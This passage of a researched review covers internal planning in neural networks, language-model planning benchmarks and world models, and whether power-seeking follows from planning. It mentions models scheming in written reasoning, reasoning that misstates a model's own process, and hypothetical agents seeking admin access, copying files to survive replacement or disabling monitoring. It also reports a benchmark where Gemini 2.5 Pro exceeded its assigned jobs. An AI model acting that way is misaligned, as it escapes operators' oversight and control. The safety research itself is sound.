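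It is also hard to predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar settings from its behaviour in familiar ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of two world models that fit the same observations but lead to opposite decisions after a change. One agent might leave its switch uncovered because it believes covers never work, and another because it believes they work only in the dark. If the lights were always on during testing, the two agents would look identical until someone turned the lights off.

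## Whether networks come to plan internally

Researchers have examined what happens inside neural networks to find out whether they learn to plan without being given a planning algorithm. Some game-playing networks clearly do. Language models also prepare for words they have not written yet, but how much they do so depends on the model and the task.

### What counts as an internal plan

The agent that chooses between the closed room and the hall might, while still at the start, have a pattern of activity in its network that represents the room where it will end up. To count as a plan, this pattern has to represent a future action or situation, exist before the agent needs it, and affect what the agent does now. Researchers could test the last condition by changing the pattern to represent the closed room. If the agent then stayed out of the hall, that would show the plan was controlling its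 first step. The Q-learning agent has no such pattern.

This standard is lower than the usual definition of planning, which also requires comparing possible courses of action. A commuter who knows only one route would meet the lower standard. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) therefore also requires the agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes a plan from a search, which generates several plans and selects the one with the best predicted outcome.

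The simplest way to look for a plan is to use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although counting takes no planning.

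Interventions give stronger evidence, because researchers change the network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes too. But forcing an unusual pattern into a network could produce an effect that never occurs when the network runs normally. The evidence is more convincing if removing a pattern the network produced by itself also changes the behaviour.

### A network that plans how to push boxes

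Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban by reward alone, with no model of the game and no search procedure. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels. An agent designed to run simulations of the game solved 84 percent after the same amount of training. The network also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

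Guez and colleagues took this as evidence of planning, but they defined planning by behaviour and did not look for a plan inside the network. A network with a large collection of good learned responses might have performed as well without planning.

Bush and colleagues trained a similar network, then trained probes to read its internal activity. For every square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether a box would next leave it and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the picture of the board, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a wall blocked the first version. The routes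 also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. They then altered the network's activity at a few squares. On the short path, the altered activity represented that the agent would never step there, and at the start of the long path, it represented a step in the appropriate direction. The agent took the long path and still solved the level 90 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered. Similar but random changes to the activity worked about 30 percent of the time. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route. This worked 56 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 32 percent for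 random changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test in 2024, on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90 percent of moves 50 steps ahead. The table compares how well four probes predicted the future with how often altering the corresponding activity changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Predictive score out of 100 (F1) | Success of the intervention |
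|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The interventions suggest that the network mostly plans where the boxes will go, though a researcher with only the predictive scores might have concluded that it used all four kinds of information to choose its actions. The 49.3 percent success rate is probably an underestimate, because the network often resisted changes that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the figure rose to 82.5 percent.

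The agent also tended to walk in circles at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. The circling seems to have given it time to plan. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early ones. Versions trained with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving replaced much of the circling with standing still.

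The agent therefore gave up a little reward to gain computing time, which is useful on almost any hard level. This is perhaps the closest these experiments come to instrumental power-seeking, though it is very mild. Because training rewards the circling, it can be explained as a habit. Nobody has shown that the network represents the purpose of the extra time.

### How the Sokoban network makes its plans

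In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared several complete plans, but they had little confidence in this negative result. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that particular parts of the network, which they call path channels, store the directions in which boxes and the agent will move from each square. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

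The connections between the path channels contain part of a model of the game. If a box is to move right, they add activity to the square on its right, where the box would land. Walls add negative activity, which travels back along a route and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over. When two routes are active for the same box, the one with slightly stronger activity suppresses the other. In one level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

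This comes close to planning in the full sense, since the network extends several routes, drops those that fail and selects one. It doesn't seem to calculate how much reward each route will bring. Training penalised every step, but the stored activity doesn't decrease with a route's length. The network usually picks short routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The network's internal preference differs from the reward used to train it, though here the difference is harmless.

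The result matters for the argument that an agent needs neither a plan nor a world model when it acts. Model-free training produced only habits in the Q-learning table because the table could hold nothing else. In a network that could do several steps of computation before each action, model-free training produced a planner with a partial world model. A developer therefore can't rule out internal planning by choosing a model-free training method. The Sokoban network also learned planning and modelling together, since the same connections predict where a box will land and extend the plan to that square.

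### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. The study used only the network, which receives one position and immediately gives a probability for each legal move. This is a slightly less clean test than Sokoban, because programs of this type usually train their networks on the results of their own search.

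The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example one with an added piece. They then copied the activity for a single square from the second run into the first. Doing this in a middle layer, for the square of the player's second move, reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 percent. For the most important of the 61 unrelated squares, the reduction was equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent on average.

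They also found a component that often copies information from the square of that later move to the square of the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 percent. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a probe identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

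The puzzles were not typical chess positions. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. This look-ahead varies a lot between positions.

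A network that looks ahead may also fail to act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these analyses on puzzles whose solutions the chess network seems to find and then forget. It concludes that look-ahead can still be working then, while learned preferences override it. Similarly, a strong player may calculate a winning sacrifice and then play a safe move out of habit. In the terms used for power-seeking, such a network can plan, but its behaviour doesn't always result from planning.

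### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it could in principle start looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line of verse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

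The researchers translated the model's activity into *features*, patterns that usually correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature there made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed too. The original line had included "like" because the model was planning a comparison with a rabbit. Suppressing the feature at other positions had no effect.

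The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its next line with the injected word 70 percent of the time, and usually wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. For instance, it followed a first line about moonlight with one about a green meadow.

The results of these interventions meet the minimal standard for a plan. There is also some sign that the model represented alternatives, since both "rabbit" and "habit" were active, but Lindsey and colleagues don't show that it compared the lines each would lead to. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the plan.

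### Preparing for later words, or only appearing to

A model can contain information about later words without having prepared for them. For example, a model reading about a trial represents the topic of law because this helps it predict the next word, and the same information will help with a word ten places later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) calls this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the model computes something of little use now because it will be useful later. Ordinary training can reward pre-caching, since a calculation at one position can improve predictions at later ones.

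Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with a myopic version that doesn't reward calculations for helping with later words. If the ordinary model does much better, it must have been preparing for those words, which is called pre-caching. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports similar evidence from Gemma 2, a more recent model. The features most involved in pre-caching contributed less to predicting the next few words than features that helped with the present word. Most of the apparent look-ahead in ordinary text therefore seems to be a by-product of predicting the present word.

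Predicting ordinary text may require little preparation for later tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares networks that learned to write strings following a simple grammar with networks that learned to find paths. Before writing a token, the grammar networks contained information mainly about the next few tokens, while the path-finding networks contained a good deal about tokens much further on. This doesn't show that the networks used the information, but it fits the idea that networks look ahead when the task requires it.

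### Where the rhyme studies disagree

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard for planning in language models. The representation of a later word must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write something suitable before it (backward planning). They tested five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant".

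The largest model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word, which comes right after the article, made the correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the failures.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The largest model found a rhyme about 60 percent of the time, and changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the new second line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original second line had. The models mostly used the first line's sound only as they neared the end of the second.

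Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. At the end of the first line, they added a vector to the activity of 23 open models to shift it from one rhyme towards another. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with a line ending in "sing", but after the shift it ended the line with "a golden light". They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have pointed towards it. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and starts at one billion parameters.

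Part of the disagreement is about where the information has to be. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) took pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on one line but replaced its activity at one position with its activity from the other line. The table shows how often the model's next line then rhymed with the other line's ending.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
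|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

At the line break, probes could detect the coming rhyme in the largest model from each of the three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. The others took the rhyme from the earlier rhyming word whenever they needed it. In Gemma-3-27B, five small components did most of the copying of the rhyme to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to sampling chance.

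Maar and colleagues intervened at the rhyming word, which was effective in most of the models they tested. But this would work even if the model did nothing about the rhyme until the last moment. Their test with the missing word is better evidence of planning, though a model could pass it by preparing only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found some features that were active a few words ahead, such as one for "night" that was active before "in the night".

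Most plausibly, small models often prepare a short phrase in advance, while planning a whole line is rarer and depends on the particular model as well as its size. Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but doesn't store its rhyme at the line break. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so current systems may well plan in ways these don't. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan than text prediction does, because a model that learns from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, such as writing "a" before "accountant".

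### When the plan is in the text

Most capable language models now write out their reasoning before they act. Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if the model writes it down and implicit if it exists only in the model's internal activity. The difference matters because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing a thousand tokens of notes therefore lets it carry out many more sequential steps and read its earlier conclusions. The Sokoban agent got extra computation much more clumsily, by walking in circles.

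A system can plan over a long horizon by writing its plan down, even if its network plans only a few words ahead internally. Suppose an agent writes that it will first ask for administrator access, then install a tool, and then run the job. These notes describe actions before the agent takes them, and may control what it does next. The lack of whole-line planning in a small model's couplets is therefore weak evidence about whether a system that reasons in writing can plan to gain power.

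Written plans are also easier to test. A researcher can delete the line about administrator access and see whether the agent still requests that access. If it does, something other than the written plan produced the request.

A model's written reasoning may follow from an unwritten plan. Earlier studies that Maar and colleagues discuss found that models given a hint towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about its research on Claude, compared this with writing rhymes. In both cases, the model settles on an ending and then works out how to get there.

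A model can also misdescribe its own calculations without any plan to mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

Internal planning matters for safety, even though written planning is more powerful, because researchers have caught models scheming by reading their written reasoning. A model that could work out a scheme internally would leave them less to read. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3 models, but they expect it to need monitoring as models grow.

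### From rhymes and chess moves to the world

The rhyming model is the furthest from planning that could involve power. Its plan concerns only its own next line, so it doesn't have to predict how anything will respond. The chess network accounts for an opponent's replies, but only on the board. The Sokoban network is in some ways the closest, because it plans about 50 steps ahead, can make irreversible mistakes, and acts differently when its plan is changed. But its world model, like AlphaGo's, covers only the game.

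To seek power, these networks would mostly still need a broader world model and goals that extend beyond the task. The experiments give no reason to think that a network would acquire either just by learning to plan. They do make it less likely that future systems will lack the ability to plan, since networks with quite different designs learned to look ahead when this helped with the task. People are also training AI agents on longer tasks that require looking ahead.

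The clearest test would be to repeat the Sokoban experiments on an agent that does office work. If the agent asked for administrator access early in a job, researchers could look for the internal activity that represents its later use of that access, and remove that activity. If the agent then stopped asking, it had been seeking the access for that later use. So far, these studies have tested only plans involving boxes, chess moves and words.

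## How well language models plan and model the world

The rhyming, chess and Sokoban networks plan in small worlds with fixed rules. An AI agent that works on a company's servers has to find a sequence of steps that reaches its goal and know what each step will do. Language models have become very good at finding the steps when someone gives them the rules. How well they know the rules themselves is harder to assess, because most long tasks need both abilities at once.

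### Planning when the rules are given

Formal planning tests come closest to measuring planning alone. The language model receives one file that lists the possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and another that describes the starting situation and the goal. In a delivery task, for example, "drive" moves a truck from one city to a connected one. The files amount to a complete world model, so the language model only has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

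Early language models were bad at planning. PlanBench, a set of planning tasks that Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2023, includes puzzles about restacking up to five blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the researchers disguised the puzzles by giving the actions and objects unrelated names, it solved almost none. A planning program treats the two versions identically, so the drop suggested that GPT-4 was recalling familiar plans rather than working them out. Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan by themselves, though they can help other programs plan. In 2024 his group tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning models", which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 98 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 53 percent of the disguised ones.

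Much harder tests have since overturned Kambhampati's conclusion. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The table shows how many tasks each solved.

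| Solver | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and uneven. Gemini won easily in two domains with repetitive action patterns, making sandwiches and collecting spanners, but Scorpion Maidu solved about twice as many planetary rover tasks (31 to 16) and more Sokoban tasks (22 to 15). Results from single attempts are also noisy. For example, Gemini solved four more delivery tasks after the researchers disguised the names.

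The model's success on the disguised domains does not seem to depend on recognising them and relying on memory. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain from its structure, but only in four of the eight domains. Its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in those four and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised. If recognition explained its success, the total should have fallen much more in the second group.

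Some of these tasks need little foresight. In the block puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which works from any starting position. Finding the *shortest* plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say planning programs still have a decisive advantage at it. They also note that the language models used vastly more computing power than the planning programs. Still, a model that solves 231 tasks with meaningless names can plan in the ordinary sense. The best models of December 2026 are also newer than any in the table.

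Even a model that plans poorly by itself can write a program that plans. *GenePlan* (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write planning programs and improve them over many rounds. On a plan-quality scale where 1 means as good as the reference plan, the programs averaged 0.91 and a standard planner averaged 0.93. Removing meaningful names severely reduced GPT-4o's ability to produce working programs, so the model still depended on them.

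### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

A model can fail at a long plan by choosing the wrong steps or by making a mistake while carrying out the right ones. A 2025 dispute was largely about this difference. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Every model's success rate fell to zero once there were enough disks. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although their length limit allowed more.

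Alex Lawsen replied in a paper written partly as a joke, with the model Claude Opus listed as an author. He pointed out that some of the Apple team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have passed them. He also found that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, even though they failed when they had to list every move.

The most informative result came from the Apple paper itself, which found that giving the models the solution method hardly helped. So the models can't have been failing only because they couldn't find the method.

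Occasional mistakes are enough to cause failures like these. If a model gets each move right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it gets all n moves right with probability p^n.

| Accuracy per move | Moves it can make with an even chance of no mistake | Chance of completing 1,023 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

A small gain in accuracy per step, from 99 to 99.9 percent, makes the sequence a model can complete about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and tested execution separately from planning by giving models the whole plan. The models had to look up a series of words in a list, find the number next to each, and keep a running total. Models that were perfect on the first step still went wrong later. They also made more mistakes when their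 earlier answers contained mistakes, a problem that reasoning models largely avoided. GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps in one go.

Software around a model can extend this much further. Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They gave the model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The larger GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 tasks, where it had to find the plan itself. A system can therefore carry out a very long plan even if its model is a weak planner, as long as the plan comes from somewhere else.

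### How long a task models can finish

Real tasks don't come with a file of rules. The best-known measurements of how well AI agents handle longer ones come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled contractors to do it. They then fit a curve to each AI agent's results:

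P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50 percent time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If h is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent would succeed on 80 percent of 10-hour tasks and 20 percent of 160-hour tasks.

METR published its newest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. In early 2026, the longest measured task length was about five hours, for Claude Opus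 4.5.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. It doesn't directly measure how long the agent works or how far ahead it looks, which is its planning horizon. METR excludes work that splits easily into separate pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. This requires memory and persistence, but an agent could do much of it by reacting to each new error, with little foresight.

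The exact figures are also uncertain. The January 2026 version of the task suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer suite adds longer tasks, though most of its human times are estimates too.

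Two reanalyses help show which parts of the trend are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the human times were treated and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Equal multiples of human time may also represent unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

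### Work without a clear answer

Most of METR's original tasks had results that a computer could check. For the new suite, METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own researchers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Epoch AI, a research group, got similar results on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

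Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such gaps are enormous. He puts the time horizon on real work, at 80 percent reliability, at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Naam reconstructed METR's measurements for these models from a different index instead of using METR's own. The human completion times may also not be comparable, since METR's contractors lack employees' background and would need longer for the same work. Naam also received the objection that some tasks are impossible, and if more than a fifth of employees' requests are, no model can reach 80 percent on them at any length. Some of the gap is real, though, since OpenAI itself says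 that its models do worse on staff requests than on METR's original tasks.

Part of the reason may be that these tasks depend more on modelling the world than on planning. To design a useful evaluation, a model has to predict how other models will respond to it and what the researchers will learn from the results. The model can't get these predictions from a file of rules, and finding out whether they were right may take weeks.

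### A board inside a network

The first strong evidence that a language model can build a model of what its text describes came from work on the board game Othello. In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only to predict the next move in millions of random games. They gave it lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training, the moves it predicted were legal more than 99.9 percent of the time.

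The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. The best probes were wrong about 2 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent on an untrained network. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different board, the network suggested moves that were legal on that board, even if no real game could have produced it. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that much simpler probes also worked when trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" instead of black from white.

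The network therefore represented the board and used that representation. But a representation of the current board is only part of the world model needed for planning. Richens and colleagues distinguish representations of a state, for which they cite the Othello study as an example, from models that predict the results of an action.

### Networks that navigate well with a bad map

A network can perform a task almost perfectly without a coherent world model. In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced valid directions nearly every time. The researchers then tested whether a network allowed the same next turns after two different routes to the same intersection, as it would if it had a coherent map. Networks trained on efficient routes usually failed this test. The researchers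 also drew a map from one network's answers. It contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over other streets at impossible angles.

Because its map was bad, a network handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced just 1 percent of its chosen turns with different ones, its success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about two thirds.

Networks trained on random wandering did much better on the map tests than those trained on sensible routes. Othello networks likewise did much better when trained on random games than on championship games. Sensible drivers never use most of the streets they pass, so their routes contain little information about those streets. Text about workplaces may have a similar gap, because people rarely describe what would have happened if somebody had done something odd.

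Vafa and colleagues extended the work to planets in 2025. They trained a network on the orbits of simulated solar systems until it predicted positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet. The forces didn't follow Newton's law, and the law that best fitted them changed with the sample of solar systems. The network could predict orbits but had not learned the single law behind them, which is also needed for other problems, such as launching a rocket. General language models, including OpenAI's o3, can easily state the law, but they also failed to apply it when given some of the forces as examples. In Othello, networks tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, so they had learned mainly the distinctions their training task required.

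### Predicting what an action will do

Large language models learn from much more varied data than taxi routes. Zhu points out that training a model to predict the next word can teach it several things, depending on what comes first in the text. The model learns to choose actions from documents that describe a situation and then what someone did, and it learns to predict consequences from documents that give an action and then the result. It learns both from a log of commands and the computer's responses.

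In 2024, language models were not yet reliable at predicting consequences. Wang, Todd and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as the simulator for simple text games. It correctly predicted changes that the player's action caused directly, such as a tap turning on, at most about 77 percent of the time. For changes that then followed by themselves, such as a cup filling up under the tap, it was right at most about 50 percent of the time. Such errors accumulate quickly, so a simulator that is right 60 percent of the time at each step gets ten steps in a row right less than 1 percent of the time.

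Models of late 2026 do far better in settings where they can experiment. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do and how to win. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent. The foundation that runs the test also recorded 62.7 percent with its standard setup, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The model was using its maximum reasoning effort when it got the lower score, so the difference probably came from the software connecting it to the games. With the better setup, Astra can learn the rules of a small new world and use them almost perfectly.

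*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how well language models write out a task's rules in full, in the kind of file that Corrêa and colleagues supplied ready-made. A planning program could find a plan from about 13 percent of the files for tasks with 10 objects, and from about 9 percent for tasks with 40. Feedback from the planner raised the 40-object figure to about 42 percent. Many files had correct syntax but described a world in which the task couldn't be done. The tasks differ from Corrêa and colleagues', so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that language models are better at planning than at writing explicit models of the world.

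### Counterfactual questions

Researchers use "counterfactual" for two kinds of test, one of which changes a familiar rule. In 2023, Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9 and to judge chess openings in which knights and bishops had swapped places. It did worse than on the usual versions, though often better than chance, so it had learned some general methods and some habits tied to the normal rules.

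The other kind is about what would have happened in a particular case, the third of Pearl's levels. Each item in CLadder, a test from 2023, has a short story with the causal connections and probabilities, followed by a yes-or-no question at one of the three levels. GPT-4, with a prompt that guided it through the calculation, was right about 83 percent of the time on association, 67 percent on intervention and 62 percent on counterfactuals, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

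Those figures are out of date. GPT-6 Astra scores 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, so the calculations in CLadder should no longer be an obstacle. But the stories in CLadder state what causes what, as the planning files do. An agent in a new office has to find that out for itself, and if it made a wrong assumption about who controls the servers, it would reach the wrong answer even if its calculations were correct.

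### Whether long tasks show a coherent world model

According to one theorem, if an agent is competent at enough goals in one environment, its policy must contain an accurate model of that environment. The measurements of agents that complete week-long tasks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, so we can't use it to conclude that those agents have such a model.

METR's suite contains a few hundred tasks in many different settings, usually with one goal in each, but the theorem requires many goals in the same setting. The agent must also have some success on every goal, relative to the best possible agent, whereas METR reports averages. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails at an achievable goal, its failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees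 nothing.

The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem because they weren't competent in its sense. They could handle millions of combinations of start and destination, but they often failed when forced to make a turn. A forced turn amounts to a goal with two parts, such as first taking a particular side street and then reaching the station.

Software agents may also do well with a rough world model because they get feedback on their mistakes. An agent that misunderstands a program can run it, read the error message and try again. Trial and error works much less well for actions that can't be undone or whose results arrive late. An agent trying to disable a monitoring system unnoticed might get only one attempt, so it would have to predict the response, and success at debugging is weak evidence that it could.

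An incoherent world model shouldn't be treated as a safeguard, because an agent can be wrong about much of a company and still see that administrator access would help with a job. The models that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes had learned a map full of impossible streets, yet they reached nearly every destination as long as nobody forced them off their route.

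## Whether observed power-seeking follows from planning

Suppose an agent expects its operators to replace it tonight and copies some files to another machine. It may have planned to use the files later, but it could also have acted out of habit, imitated something or misread an instruction. The log would look the same in each case, so we learn little about whether models plan by counting how often they do this.

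Researchers can learn more by changing the situation, as psychologists did when they spoiled the rats' pellets. If the agent copies files to finish the job, it should stop when the copies would be useless and copy files more often when nothing else would work. But an agent can respond only to changes it has noticed, so a planner with poor information may seem to be acting from habit. An agent may also adjust its behavior without planning when it acts, because it has learned to respond to signs that an action is useful, as the Q-learning agent learned to follow the sign in the hall.

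### Overstepping by mistake

Some behavior that looks like power-seeking is only confusion. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven language models maintenance jobs on a Linux computer, in runs of ten, and checked whether the models took more access or resources than a job needed. Another model, acting as judge, flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4 percent of all jobs.

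Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate, at 5.6 percent after correction for the judge's errors. It could see the names of upcoming jobs, and after finishing one it often started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what the job involved. The extra work went beyond its assigned task but served no further goal. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of Gemini's rate to this kind of hallucination.

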